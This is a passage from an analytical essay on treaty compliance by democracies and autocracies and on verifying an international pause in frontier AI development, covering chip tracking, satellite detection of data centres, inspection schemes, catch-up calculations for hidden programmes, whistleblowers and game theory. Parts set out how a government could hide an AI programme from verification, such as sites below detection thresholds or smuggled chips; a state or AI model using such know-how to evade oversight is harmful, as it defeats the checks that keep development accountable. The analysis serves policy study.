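This evidence is about who wants nuclear weapons, not about who breaks a promise not to build them. Stalin broke no such promise when he built his bomb, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist until 1968. Way and Weeks cite Miller and Sagan's argument that democracies keep their commitments longer once they have joined the treaty. Way and Weeks also cite Kroenig, who found that democracies were more likely to proliferate, perhaps because nuclear weapons can be popular with voters.

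### Officials' preferences and UN votes

Newer research tries to measure preferences directly. Schmid and colleagues designed an experiment with 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, both democracies and autocracies. The officials consider hypothetical treaties that vary in their subject, the values they represent, how parties enforce them, and how well other democracies and autocracies comply. Comparing the answers should show which features make officials favour compliance.

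The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies do, especially with treaties on social and political reform. They expect a smaller gap for agreements that are technical, that respect national autonomy, or that most other autocracies keep. The gap is hard to predict for an arms agreement, which is technical but restricts a government's freedom in the matter it cares about most.

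Even a clear result would be weak evidence about secret programmes. Most Soviet diplomats who worked on the BWC would probably have told an interviewer that their country should comply with it, and few of them knew that it would not comply. Officials in an autocracy may also hesitate to tell a researcher what they think.

Support for arms control is easier to observe than compliance, because governments vote on it at the United Nations. Tobias Risse studied General Assembly votes from 1994 to 2016, classifying 1,178 resolutions by hand. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control*, he found that more democratic states gave more support to limits on conventional weapons. He found no overall link between democracy and support for limits on nuclear weapons, but democracies supported nuclear proposals from other democracies more than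 those from autocracies.

A state can easily vote for a limit it does not intend to keep. Great powers also share some interests whether they are democracies or autocracies. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States and Russia both voted in November 2025 against two resolutions calling for more scrutiny of military AI.

### States choose which promises to make

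Governments choose which agreements to sign, which complicates any count of compliance. Scholars had observed that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them. In response, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) compared relying on that record to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

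They define a treaty's difficulty, or depth, as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the agreement, so deterring cheating takes a longer punishment. In their model, a threat to restore high tariffs for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5%, but no threat, even of permanent retaliation, can support a cut of more than about 37%.

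Many Cold War arms agreements were shallow in this sense. The 1972 interim agreement on long-range nuclear weapons froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers when the United States was building none. The 1979 SALT II treaty would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%. Keeping agreements like these shows little about a government's capacity for restraint. Downs and colleagues accept that the later treaties, which removed whole classes of missiles and many conventional weapons, were deeper. But the Soviet political system was changing so fast that it is hard to say how many of those weapons Moscow would have kept without a treaty.

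The problem especially affects comparisons between regimes, which may differ in how carefully they choose what to sign. Suppose two governments each consider 100 agreements and would keep 60 of them. One has to persuade a sceptical parliament, and signs those 60 and three others. The other signs all 100. Their compliance rates are 95% and 60%, although they are equally willing to comply. This could explain part of Chyzh's finding that bosses sign more and comply less. A prospective partner should still care about the difference, because the careful government is much more likely to keep an agreement it has signed.

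Scholars disagree about whether signing a treaty changes what a government does. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein examined the promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict certain foreign payments. She concluded that the legal commitment had little effect beyond the conditions that led states to make it. A reply, *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), argued that treaties do constrain governments. It conceded that states do not sign at random, but argued that governments that take commitments seriously should not be expected to.

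Some governments sign agreements precisely because they do not intend to comply. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that some autocrats join the torture ban and then openly violate it to show domestic opponents how far they will go to stay in power. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention while planning to break it, but it planned to do so in secret. We therefore cannot correct for selection, meaning differences in which governments choose to sign, by assuming that every signatory intended to comply.

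### Breaches missing from the record

The other obstacle is that researchers can count only the breaches somebody has discovered. Suppose democracies and autocracies each secretly break 10 of every 100 agreements. If outsiders eventually learn of eight of the democracies' breaches but only four of the autocracies', the recorded violation rates will be 8% and 4%. Autocracies will seem to cheat half as often as democracies, although both cheat equally often. In a short history of arms control violations, the Hoover Institution notes that secret breaches are especially hard to monitor in dictatorships and closed societies.

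There is also an opposite bias, which inflates autocracies' share of the known breaches. Western intelligence services watch Russia and North Korea much more closely than they watch Canada, and Western governments publish many of the accusations that researchers then count. These governments may also be slower to accuse a friend. We can't tell which bias is larger without knowing how many breaches remain hidden. The earlier table of discovered cases contains only autocracies, but it is not a representative sample of all governments.

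The naval treaties between the world wars show how much a count of violations depends on who is counting. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited a converted aircraft carrier to 33,000 tons. Two American carriers weighed about 36,000 tons, which the United States justified by a generous reading of another clause. Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their announced size by about 20%. Downs and colleagues cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who held that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. An American official counting breaches at the time would have known more about his own navy's than about Japan's.

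### Democracies that hid forbidden work

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having tanks, military aircraft or chemical weapons. The elected governments of the Weimar Republic spent much of the next 14 years evading it. Because Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927, the army moved some of the forbidden work to the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go and an autocratic government could keep the work secret. German pilots trained at Lipetsk from 1925, and tank crews later trained near Kazan.

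The press and parliament, which should make secrets hard to keep in a democracy, did expose this one. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the cooperation, and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced it in parliament. The cabinet lost a vote of confidence the next day. The work in Russia continued until 1933, after Hitler had come to power, despite this apparent audience cost. In 1931 a court imprisoned Carl von Ossietzky, the editor of a magazine that had written about secret military aviation. Many Germans thought the victors had forced an unjust treaty on them, so a politician risked little by breaking it, much less than a journalist did by reporting the violation.

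Unlike the losing side at Versailles, which had little choice about signing, South Korea chose to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975. Its record allows a comparison between dictatorship and democracy in the same country. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), scientists at a state research institute tried a chemical method of enriching uranium between 1979 and 1981, and did an experiment to separate plutonium in 1982. South Korea was then under military-backed rule. Between 1993 and 2000, after free elections had begun, scientists at the same institute carried out at least ten undeclared experiments related to enriching uranium with lasers.

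The amounts were tiny. The laser work produced about 200 milligrams of uranium, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77%, and a bomb would need more than 100,000 times as much. But the government did not report the material, as it was obliged to do, and then misled inspectors who asked. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium at the old reactor site. South Korea did not acknowledge the plutonium experiment when the IAEA asked about it in 1999, and explained it only in March 2004, after new samples had confirmed the finding. It also refused requests to visit the laser centre in 2002 and 2003, and said the research there used no nuclear material.

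South Korea admitted the laser experiments in August 2004, six months after a new agreement gave the IAEA wider powers and required fuller declarations. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* similarly says that the scientists' institute did not tell its ministry until that June, apparently because it thought it could hide such a small quantity of material. A diplomat in Vienna told the Arms Control Association that senior officials probably knew, since the work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment.

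If the government's account is true, a democracy's leaders had the same trouble knowing what their laboratories were doing as the rulers described earlier, and as the White House had with the CIA's toxin store. If the diplomat was right, democratic officials deliberately deceived inspectors. In either case, more than a decade of competitive elections and a free press had not exposed the plutonium experiment. Inspectors found it by taking samples, and the new duty to declare led to the disclosure of the laser work. Openness helped to a lesser extent, since published information gave the IAEA enough to ask about the chemical experiment.

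The IAEA's Board of Governors called South Korea's failures a "serious concern" but noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant and that the work seemed to have stopped. It did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. South Korea's cooperation after it admitted the work was a good reason for leniency, but its alliance with the United States probably helped too.

### Leaving an agreement openly

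As far as anyone knows, the United States has more often left arms agreements than secretly broken them. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. In May 2018 President Trump abandoned the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it accused Russia of violating. Autocracies also leave agreements openly. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Russia left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2023.

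Democratic politics contributed to the American exits. *Brakeman or booster?* compares 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021, and finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate was one of the factors that undermined arms control after the Cold War. Audience costs protect an agreement only while the domestic audience wants it. Trump had campaigned against the Iran agreement, so he would have lost political support by keeping it.

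Open withdrawal usually does less damage to the other party than secret violation, because that party can respond at once. Within a day of the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by a pending treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. If a country needs two years to rebuild a weapon it has given up, six months' notice of withdrawal leaves it at a disadvantage for a year and a half. If the other side cheats in secret instead, and discovery takes as long as it did with Biopreparat, the disadvantage lasts more than 16 years.

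But notice of withdrawal helps a partner only if it can still catch up. Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled a reactor core with concrete, neither of which it could quickly undo when the United States left the deal. A government can also prepare a breach in secret and withdraw when it is ready, as North Korea did. Withdrawal may also damage an agreement more than cheating does. The BWC stayed in force for its other members despite the Soviet violation, whereas Iran began exceeding its limits about a year after the United States withdrew.

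The prospect of withdrawal also reduces what a democracy can offer. If each new president has a 25% chance of abandoning an agreement, it has only a 42% chance of surviving three changes of president. An autocrat who expects to stay in power can offer more continuity, though he may change his own mind. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation* finds that between 1971 and 2009 autocrats who expected to rule for a long time were more willing to sign treaties protecting foreign investors. Those who felt insecure wanted to keep their freedom to act. A ruler's expected time in office may therefore matter to a partner as much as how he came to power.

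### What regime type predicts

Personalist rule is the feature most consistently associated with unreliability. Personalist rulers meet more resistance when they make threats, are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and, if they rule through a party, break more of the treaties they sign. These findings are less independent than they appear, because Weeks worked on two of the three studies and both relied heavily on the same classification of autocracies. None of the three studies measures secret violations of arms agreements, and the largest known one began under a party regime.

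Weeks's criteria suggest asking who controls China's security services and senior appointments, and whether other party leaders could still remove Xi Jinping. If they could not, the evidence on personalist regimes would be more relevant to China than the evidence on party regimes. But even a collective leadership would be reassuring only if some of its members wanted to keep the agreement.

Regime type also cannot explain why one government keeps some agreements and breaks others. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet Union kept the 1987 missile treaty, which had close verification, while breaking the BWC, which had none. This comparison holds the country, party and leader constant, which none of the statistical studies can do. It does not prove that verification caused the difference, since a government is more willing to accept inspectors when it already intends to comply, and Gorbachev wanted the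 missile treaty. Still, South Korea's scientists continued undeclared experiments after the country became a democracy, and the government admitted the laser work only once inspectors had stronger powers.

Autocracies may differ from democracies more in the size of their secret violations than in the number. No known peacetime violation by a democracy approaches the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Weimar Germany had to do some of its most sensitive work abroad, and newspapers still found out. South Korea's experiments involved a handful of scientists at a time. A larger programme in a democracy could have stayed hidden, but it would have had to remain secret through changes of government, with many more people free to talk about it.

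## How much of a secret AI programme could be seen from outside

How long a forbidden programme stays hidden depends partly on what it needs. Vaccine factories also buy almost everything a biological weapons programme needs, and microbes multiply, so a government can grow a large stock from a small sample. The most capable AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can make. But a trained model is just a file, so copying it is easier than growing a microbe.

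A data centre, like a fermenter, can be used for permitted or forbidden work, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Outsiders therefore have to learn both where the equipment is and what it is being used for.

| What the programme needs | Satellites | Suppliers' records | Inspectors | Informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nothing directly | How many exist and who first bought them | Where declared chips are and what they are doing | Smuggling and diversion |
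| Electricity | Substations and power lines at large sites | Unusually steady demand, if the utility cooperates | Whether power use fits the declared work | Little beyond the location |
| Buildings | Cooling equipment at large sites | Orders for construction and cooling | What is inside | The location, from builders and guards |
| People | Almost nothing | Hiring and pay | Answers in interviews | The purpose of the work |
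| Algorithms | Nothing | Nothing | Code and experiment logs at declared laboratories | The methods, from the few who know them |

### Chips, power and buildings

Chips are the easiest of these to track because so few companies are involved in making them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, or stop production as a last resort. The inspectors who traced Iraq's growth media did not have the advantage of so few suppliers.

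Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace most of the others and leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know a chip's owner may still not know where it is. Epoch had identified the buildings for only 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for very large sites.

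Suppliers' records also show only the first buyer, who may resell the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found such a wide range for the total that it called for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

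The smugglers had to evade only the American government. Under an agreement, Beijing would also have promised to account for the chips. But smugglers do not keep reliable records, so Beijing might be unable to account for smuggled chips even if it tried. American analysts could then take the gap in its accounts as proof of cheating, as they did with Iraq in 2002. China also makes its own AI chips, which leave no foreign sales records, so foreigners would need inspectors inside the factories to count them.

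Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night and must shed as much heat. That usually takes cooling towers or big chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Electricity records are less distinctive, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and foreigners can see the records only if the local utility shares them.

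The 10-megawatt limit is based on that single public test. Intelligence agencies may do better, but no one in the test was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be hard to conceal but cannot rule it out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. That seems right, since an image can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

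### Research that leaves almost no trace

Physical evidence matters less if the forbidden work is research into better algorithms, the methods used to train and run models. A better algorithm gets the same result with less computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half of the innovations took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

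Other ideas need far more chips to test. Developers report that many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that some of the most valuable innovations help much more at large scale. A secret team with a few chips could therefore collect promising ideas without learning which work at full size. If its government then used one to train a large model at a declared data centre, inspectors who read the training code might notice an unfamiliar method. Scher considers such code reviews especially valuable.

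Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. With colleagues, he drafted a treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and monitor runs above 10^22 and clusters of more than 16 H100s. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

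The 16-chip threshold makes sense as a way to enforce the limit on training. But a site at that threshold is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find, and a laboratory below it could have developed about half of the innovations Barnett examined. The treaty therefore also bans certain research outright and requires each government to prevent that research within its borders.

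Other governments would want to check that nobody was doing such research, and the checks could be worse than those for chips. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in his own name, thinks the surveillance needed to be confident of this would be "extremely scary in itself". Scher also warns that governments could use some of the checks for political repression. An autocracy might mind the surveillance less than a democracy would. But it could watch all its own researchers and not share what it learned, so the surveillance would not necessarily reassure other governments.

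### What inspectors could check

Most proposals concentrate on data centres that governments have declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks:

1. Security features inside the chips keep a record of what the chips have done.
2. Devices on the network cables intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
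3. Sensors measure power use and similar signals, while trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Each country's intelligence agencies look for violations in their usual ways.

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if governments built it fully. But they expect a determined government could get round the three hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but how well they would work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues consider only rules for thousands of chips running for months, so the scheme would not cover small experiments.

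Using several layers of verification helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of the six layers has an even chance of missing a violation. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is less than 2%. But the three hardware checks work only on chips that have them built in or added later. At a hidden site full of older chips, only the other three layers remain, and the chance that they all miss the violation is 12.5%. Even that estimate is optimistic because the layers' failures are connected. For example, a security service that keeps scientists away from foreign embassies can also coach them for interviews.

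Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre that could examine each side's data without revealing it to the other. Scher and Thiergart catalogued as many as a hundred possible measures in 2025, from tamper-proof cameras to tracking where AI researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten compared this catalogue with seven other proposals and found that the proposals focused more on stopping misuse of monitored chips than on finding hidden ones.

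Scher's 2026 paper adds 28 ways of checking limits on research. He calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge and is unsure how easy verification would be. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) also treats detecting undeclared facilities as a critical problem for agreements to limit AI.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, are much more confident. They argue that governments could send inspectors instead of waiting for new hardware. Their proposal for "whole-lab inspection", published in the online magazine AI Frontiers in August, would place Chinese inspectors inside American AI companies and American inspectors inside Chinese ones. The inspectors could question staff, examine equipment and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips had been doing, but could not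 change anything.

AI companies already log much of this for their own purposes. The inspectors could have AI systems search the logs for possible violations, then investigate suspicious cases themselves. Choussat and Khoja think this would be enough to enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on how long AI systems may work without supervision or a ban on letting them design their successors. They are probably right that a large forbidden training run would be very hard to hide in a laboratory that both sides know about.

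One objection to inspections is that the inspectors would learn the companies' trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that rival states can steal these anyway. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes researchers who had interviewed laboratory staff and said that security had improved but was still completely inadequate against a state. But a government may prefer to fix poor security rather than invite its rival in. Carlsmith adds that anything inspectors learn could go straight to a hidden project in their own country. If so, the access that makes declared laboratories safe would help an undeclared one catch up. Coe and Vaynman found a version of this problem in weapons inspections.

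The other weakness is undeclared laboratories. Choussat and Khoja point out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But in 1988 the Soviet government was admitting American inspectors to its missile sites while hiding its biological weapons programme elsewhere. To rule out a hidden AI laboratory, Choussat and Khoja rely mainly on chip makers' production and sales records, with satellite images and electricity use as an extra precaution. The smuggling estimates are so uncertain that those records do not yet justify Choussat and Khoja's confidence.

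### How soon a small hidden programme could catch up

A hidden laboratory with few chips might still become dangerous if its algorithms kept improving. Carlsmith illustrates this with a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose the leading developer stops completely, and a cheat carries on with a share s of the leader's compute. If the halving time is h months, the cheat draws level after

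h × log₂(1/s)

months. A cheat with 10% of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. With 1% it needs about 6.6 halvings, or 53 months. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so the range is wide:

| Halving time | Cheat with 10% of the leader's compute | Cheat with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
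| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Ho and colleagues studied models released up to 2023, before AI systems did much AI research, so eight months may be a poor estimate of the current halving time. If the halving time were four months, the two waits would be 13 and 27 months.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The cheat can keep up the old rate of progress alone. The whole field produced that rate, including companies with many more chips and researchers who published their results.
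- The cheat begins with the leader's best algorithms. If it begins with worse ones, it needs longer.
- The cheat gets no more chips. If it could double its stock every year, a cheat that began with 10% would draw level in about 16 months.
- The leader does not improve its own algorithms during the pause.
- Drawing level means being able to train an equally capable model. The cheat would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

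The first assumption probably matters most. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. If that relationship holds here and the leader alone had been producing the eight-month rate, a cheat with 10% of the leader's compute would work at 32% of its pace and need about seven years. A cheat with 1% would work at 10% of the leader's pace and need about 44 years. Carlsmith also expects progress to slow during a pause, but he notes that automated research could speed it up. The uncertainty about how strongly the pace of research depends on compute is therefore much larger than the confidence interval in the table suggests.

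This uncertainty affects how seriously to take the few chips that inspectors would miss. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development and put off superintelligence until 2040. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Carlsmith's calculation, a cheat with 1.5% of a paused leader's compute would catch up in about four years. Catching up is a different outcome from gaining a decisive advantage, but much of the gap between the estimates seems to come from the scenario's assumption that progress depends heavily on compute.

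The cheat's compute should also be compared with the leader's, rather than with the world's. A million missing chips would be about 5% of the world's stock, but a quarter of the leader's if the leader owned a fifth of all chips. At the eight-month rate, a cheat with 5% of the leader's compute would catch up in 35 months, and one with 25% would catch up in 16.

Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building the most dangerous systems, but he doubts that they could stay confident for decades. His conclusion seems reasonable if those countries control most of the chips from the start, because a cheat that starts with few chips would need longer to build such a system.

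### If hardly anyone needs to know

Pasechnik could expose Biopreparat because it needed senior scientists like him. For now, frontier AI research also needs people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands can contribute much to it, few enough to keep track of. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. An intelligence service might notice a secret AI programme in the same way if a group of well-known AI researchers stopped publishing.

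But AI companies are automating AI research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. He argues that a secret project needs both experts and compute until AI systems are good enough at research, and only compute after that. AI systems are also easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

Automation could make leaks much less likely by reducing the number of people who know about a secret programme. In the earlier example of Soviet secrecy, each person who knew the truth had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government. At that rate, if 500 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks within five years is about 22%. If automation reduces the number to 50, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

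Even an automated project needs people to build the data centre and to install and repair its chips. Their reports might be more useful than those of a worker at one of Biopreparat's cover factories, because an undeclared data centre would be a violation whatever its purpose. But construction workers may not know what their government has declared. The people who know that, and who understand the project's purpose, would probably be a small group of trusted officials with a lot to lose.

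Automation could also help inspectors at declared laboratories, though not at sites they do not know about. AI systems can leave a record of everything they write and run, and other AI systems can search that record for banned experiments. Scher notes that closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

The case for protecting whistleblowers is that a few insiders may be enough to expose a secret project if they have good reason to talk. Scher suggests rewarding people who report secret AI projects, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. The commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests anonymous channels and asylum for the whistleblower's family. If such a scheme raised each insider's yearly chance of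 talking from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then 50 insiders would be as likely to expose a project as 500 were before.

Whistleblowing would not work equally well in every country. An American engineer could report a violation, hire a lawyer and stay in the country. A Chinese official would probably have to leave first, as the Soviet bioweapons scientists Pasechnik and Alibek left their country, and would need to get the family out too. Whistleblower programmes may therefore do more to reassure China about American compliance than to reassure the United States about China's.

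Interviews have the same weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and Baker and colleagues count interviews among the simplest checks to introduce. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse by foreign inspectors, but an official in the room would remind the researcher what could happen after the inspectors leave. Scher would support research into better lie detection, though scientists have not shown that existing polygraph tests are reliable for screening staff.

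Scher also proposes that leaders publicly tell their subordinates to report forbidden work, even if a superior has ordered it. As a precedent, he cites CIA director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 told employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Even so, the CIA's forbidden store of shellfish toxin took two more years to come to light. Despite these difficulties, Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. That is plausible as long as such projects need many people.

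### Whether anyone could respond in time

Gan puts the problem of responding in time as a simple condition. If outsiders take D months to detect a breach and ℓ months to respond, and the cheat needs T months to catch up, the response comes in time only if

D + ℓ < T

Gan's example is a rival country, six months behind the leader, that agrees to a pause and then secretly resumes its main programme, whereas Carlsmith's is a small laboratory working with leftover chips. Gan's rival would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months.

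The time available to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips even though neither may use them to develop more capable models. A rival that starts cheating a year into the pause has more compute and catches up in 8.6 months. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but the pattern should hold whenever compute keeps growing. Limiting how many chips each country may install, as well as how it may use them, would make the available time shrink more slowly.

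The historical record is not encouraging about such deadlines, since even inspectors with the run of Iraq needed more than four years.

With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating unattractive when the pause begins. But if the rival cheats anyway, it has a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that is unsure what its rival wants may find that risk hard to accept. Better monitoring would raise the odds of detection, but it costs money. In Gan's example, after about 19 months, deterring a breach costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep cooperating for about 32 months.

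A cheater can also catch up without achieving breakout. In Gan's example, it overtakes a paused leader but falls behind again, because the leader restarts and develops faster. The cheater gains only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a war or a crisis.

The simplest response to a breach is to end the pause. Iklé would class this as a restorative measure, which he thought deterred very little. In Gan's model, the threat of doing so works because the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and a race only 1, before the cost of monitoring. A government that does not think racing is dangerous would value the race more highly, so the threat would deter it less.

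Governments could also cut off the supply of chips. Choussat and Khoja suggest export controls on a country that refuses or expels inspectors, since the chip industry depends on so few companies. These would stop a cheating country from adding chips, which matters a good deal if research depends heavily on compute. But the country could keep using the chips it already had, so the controls might do very little against a hidden laboratory whose algorithms were steadily improving.

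A harsher response is sabotage. Some strategists think the threat of it already holds countries back, because each could wreck a rival's AI project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Carlsmith calls this kind of mutual threat "dangerously unstable", partly because it depends on neither side developing good defences. But he thinks an agreement may still need the threat of attack to back it up, in case one side throws out the inspectors. Countries might agree to build their approved data centres in places that the other side could easily attack.

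Attacks on a secret AI programme would work best against large, known sites. A government cannot attack a laboratory it has not found, and destroying the building would not destroy copies of the models held elsewhere or what the researchers had learned. Attacks also risk war between nuclear-armed states. Carlsmith warns that such a war could threaten humanity's future. Choussat and Khoja include sabotage among their fallback measures, but accept that retaliation could lead to a wider conflict.

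The evidence for an attack would often be weak as well. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. Its monitors raise an alarm in 80% of cases where a rival is cheating and in 10% of cases where it is not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

so about seven alarms in ten would be false. The government could ask for an inspection or wait for more intelligence before acting, but two years into Gan's pause it would have less than six months to detect the breach, make sure of it and respond.

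## Whether a ruler would and could hold AI development back at home

Verification matters less if a ruler wants to hold back anyway. The Soviet leaders wanted the weapons they had promised not to build, so only fear of exposure could have restrained them. A ruler who thinks an advanced AI system would endanger him as well as everyone else has his own reason to keep an agreement, but he would still have to make his companies, provinces and army comply.

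### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

Carlsmith imagines two rival countries that could each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The leader of one country believes that if his country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and that if humanity survives, his country will shape the world order. If the rival builds it first, he puts the chance of extinction at 60%, and the rival shapes the world order if humanity survives. If neither rushes, researchers have time to make the technology safer, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order ends up somewhere between those two outcomes.

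What he should do depends on how much he cares about who leads, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose he values extinction at 0, a world led by his own country at 1, one led by his rival at 0.2, and a shared one at 0.6. If both rush, suppose each has an even chance of winning. His expected values are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| He holds back | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| He rushes | 0.50 | 0.29 |

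If the rival rushes, the ruler does better by rushing too. If the rival holds back, he does slightly better by also holding back, because rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Axios described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Carlsmith's version is what game theorists call a stag hunt, where neither side gains by changing course alone if both are rushing or both are holding back. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and may settle for a hare if they doubt one another.

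With these values, the ruler should still hold back only if he is more than 84% confident that his rival is doing the same, because he loses about five times as much if he trusts the rival and is wrong as he gains if he is right. If he minded a rival-led world less, valuing it at 0.5 and a shared one at 0.75, he would need to be only more than 46% confident. Governments that fear each other more therefore need more reliable verification.

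The game is no longer a stag hunt if the ruler cares enough about winning. Suppose he considers a world led by his rival as bad as extinction, and values a shared world at 0.5. If the rival holds back, he gets 0.45 by also holding back and 0.50 by rushing, so he is in a prisoner's dilemma.

It also disappears if he thinks the danger is small. Suppose he puts the risk of extinction at 5% if anyone rushes and 1% if nobody does. With the original values, he gets 0.95 if he rushes while the rival holds back, and 0.59 if both hold back. If he also expects to win an open race six times out of ten, the race is worth about 0.65 to him, so even an agreement that both sides kept would look worse to him than no agreement. He might sign one anyway, because he would most like the rival to stop while he continues.

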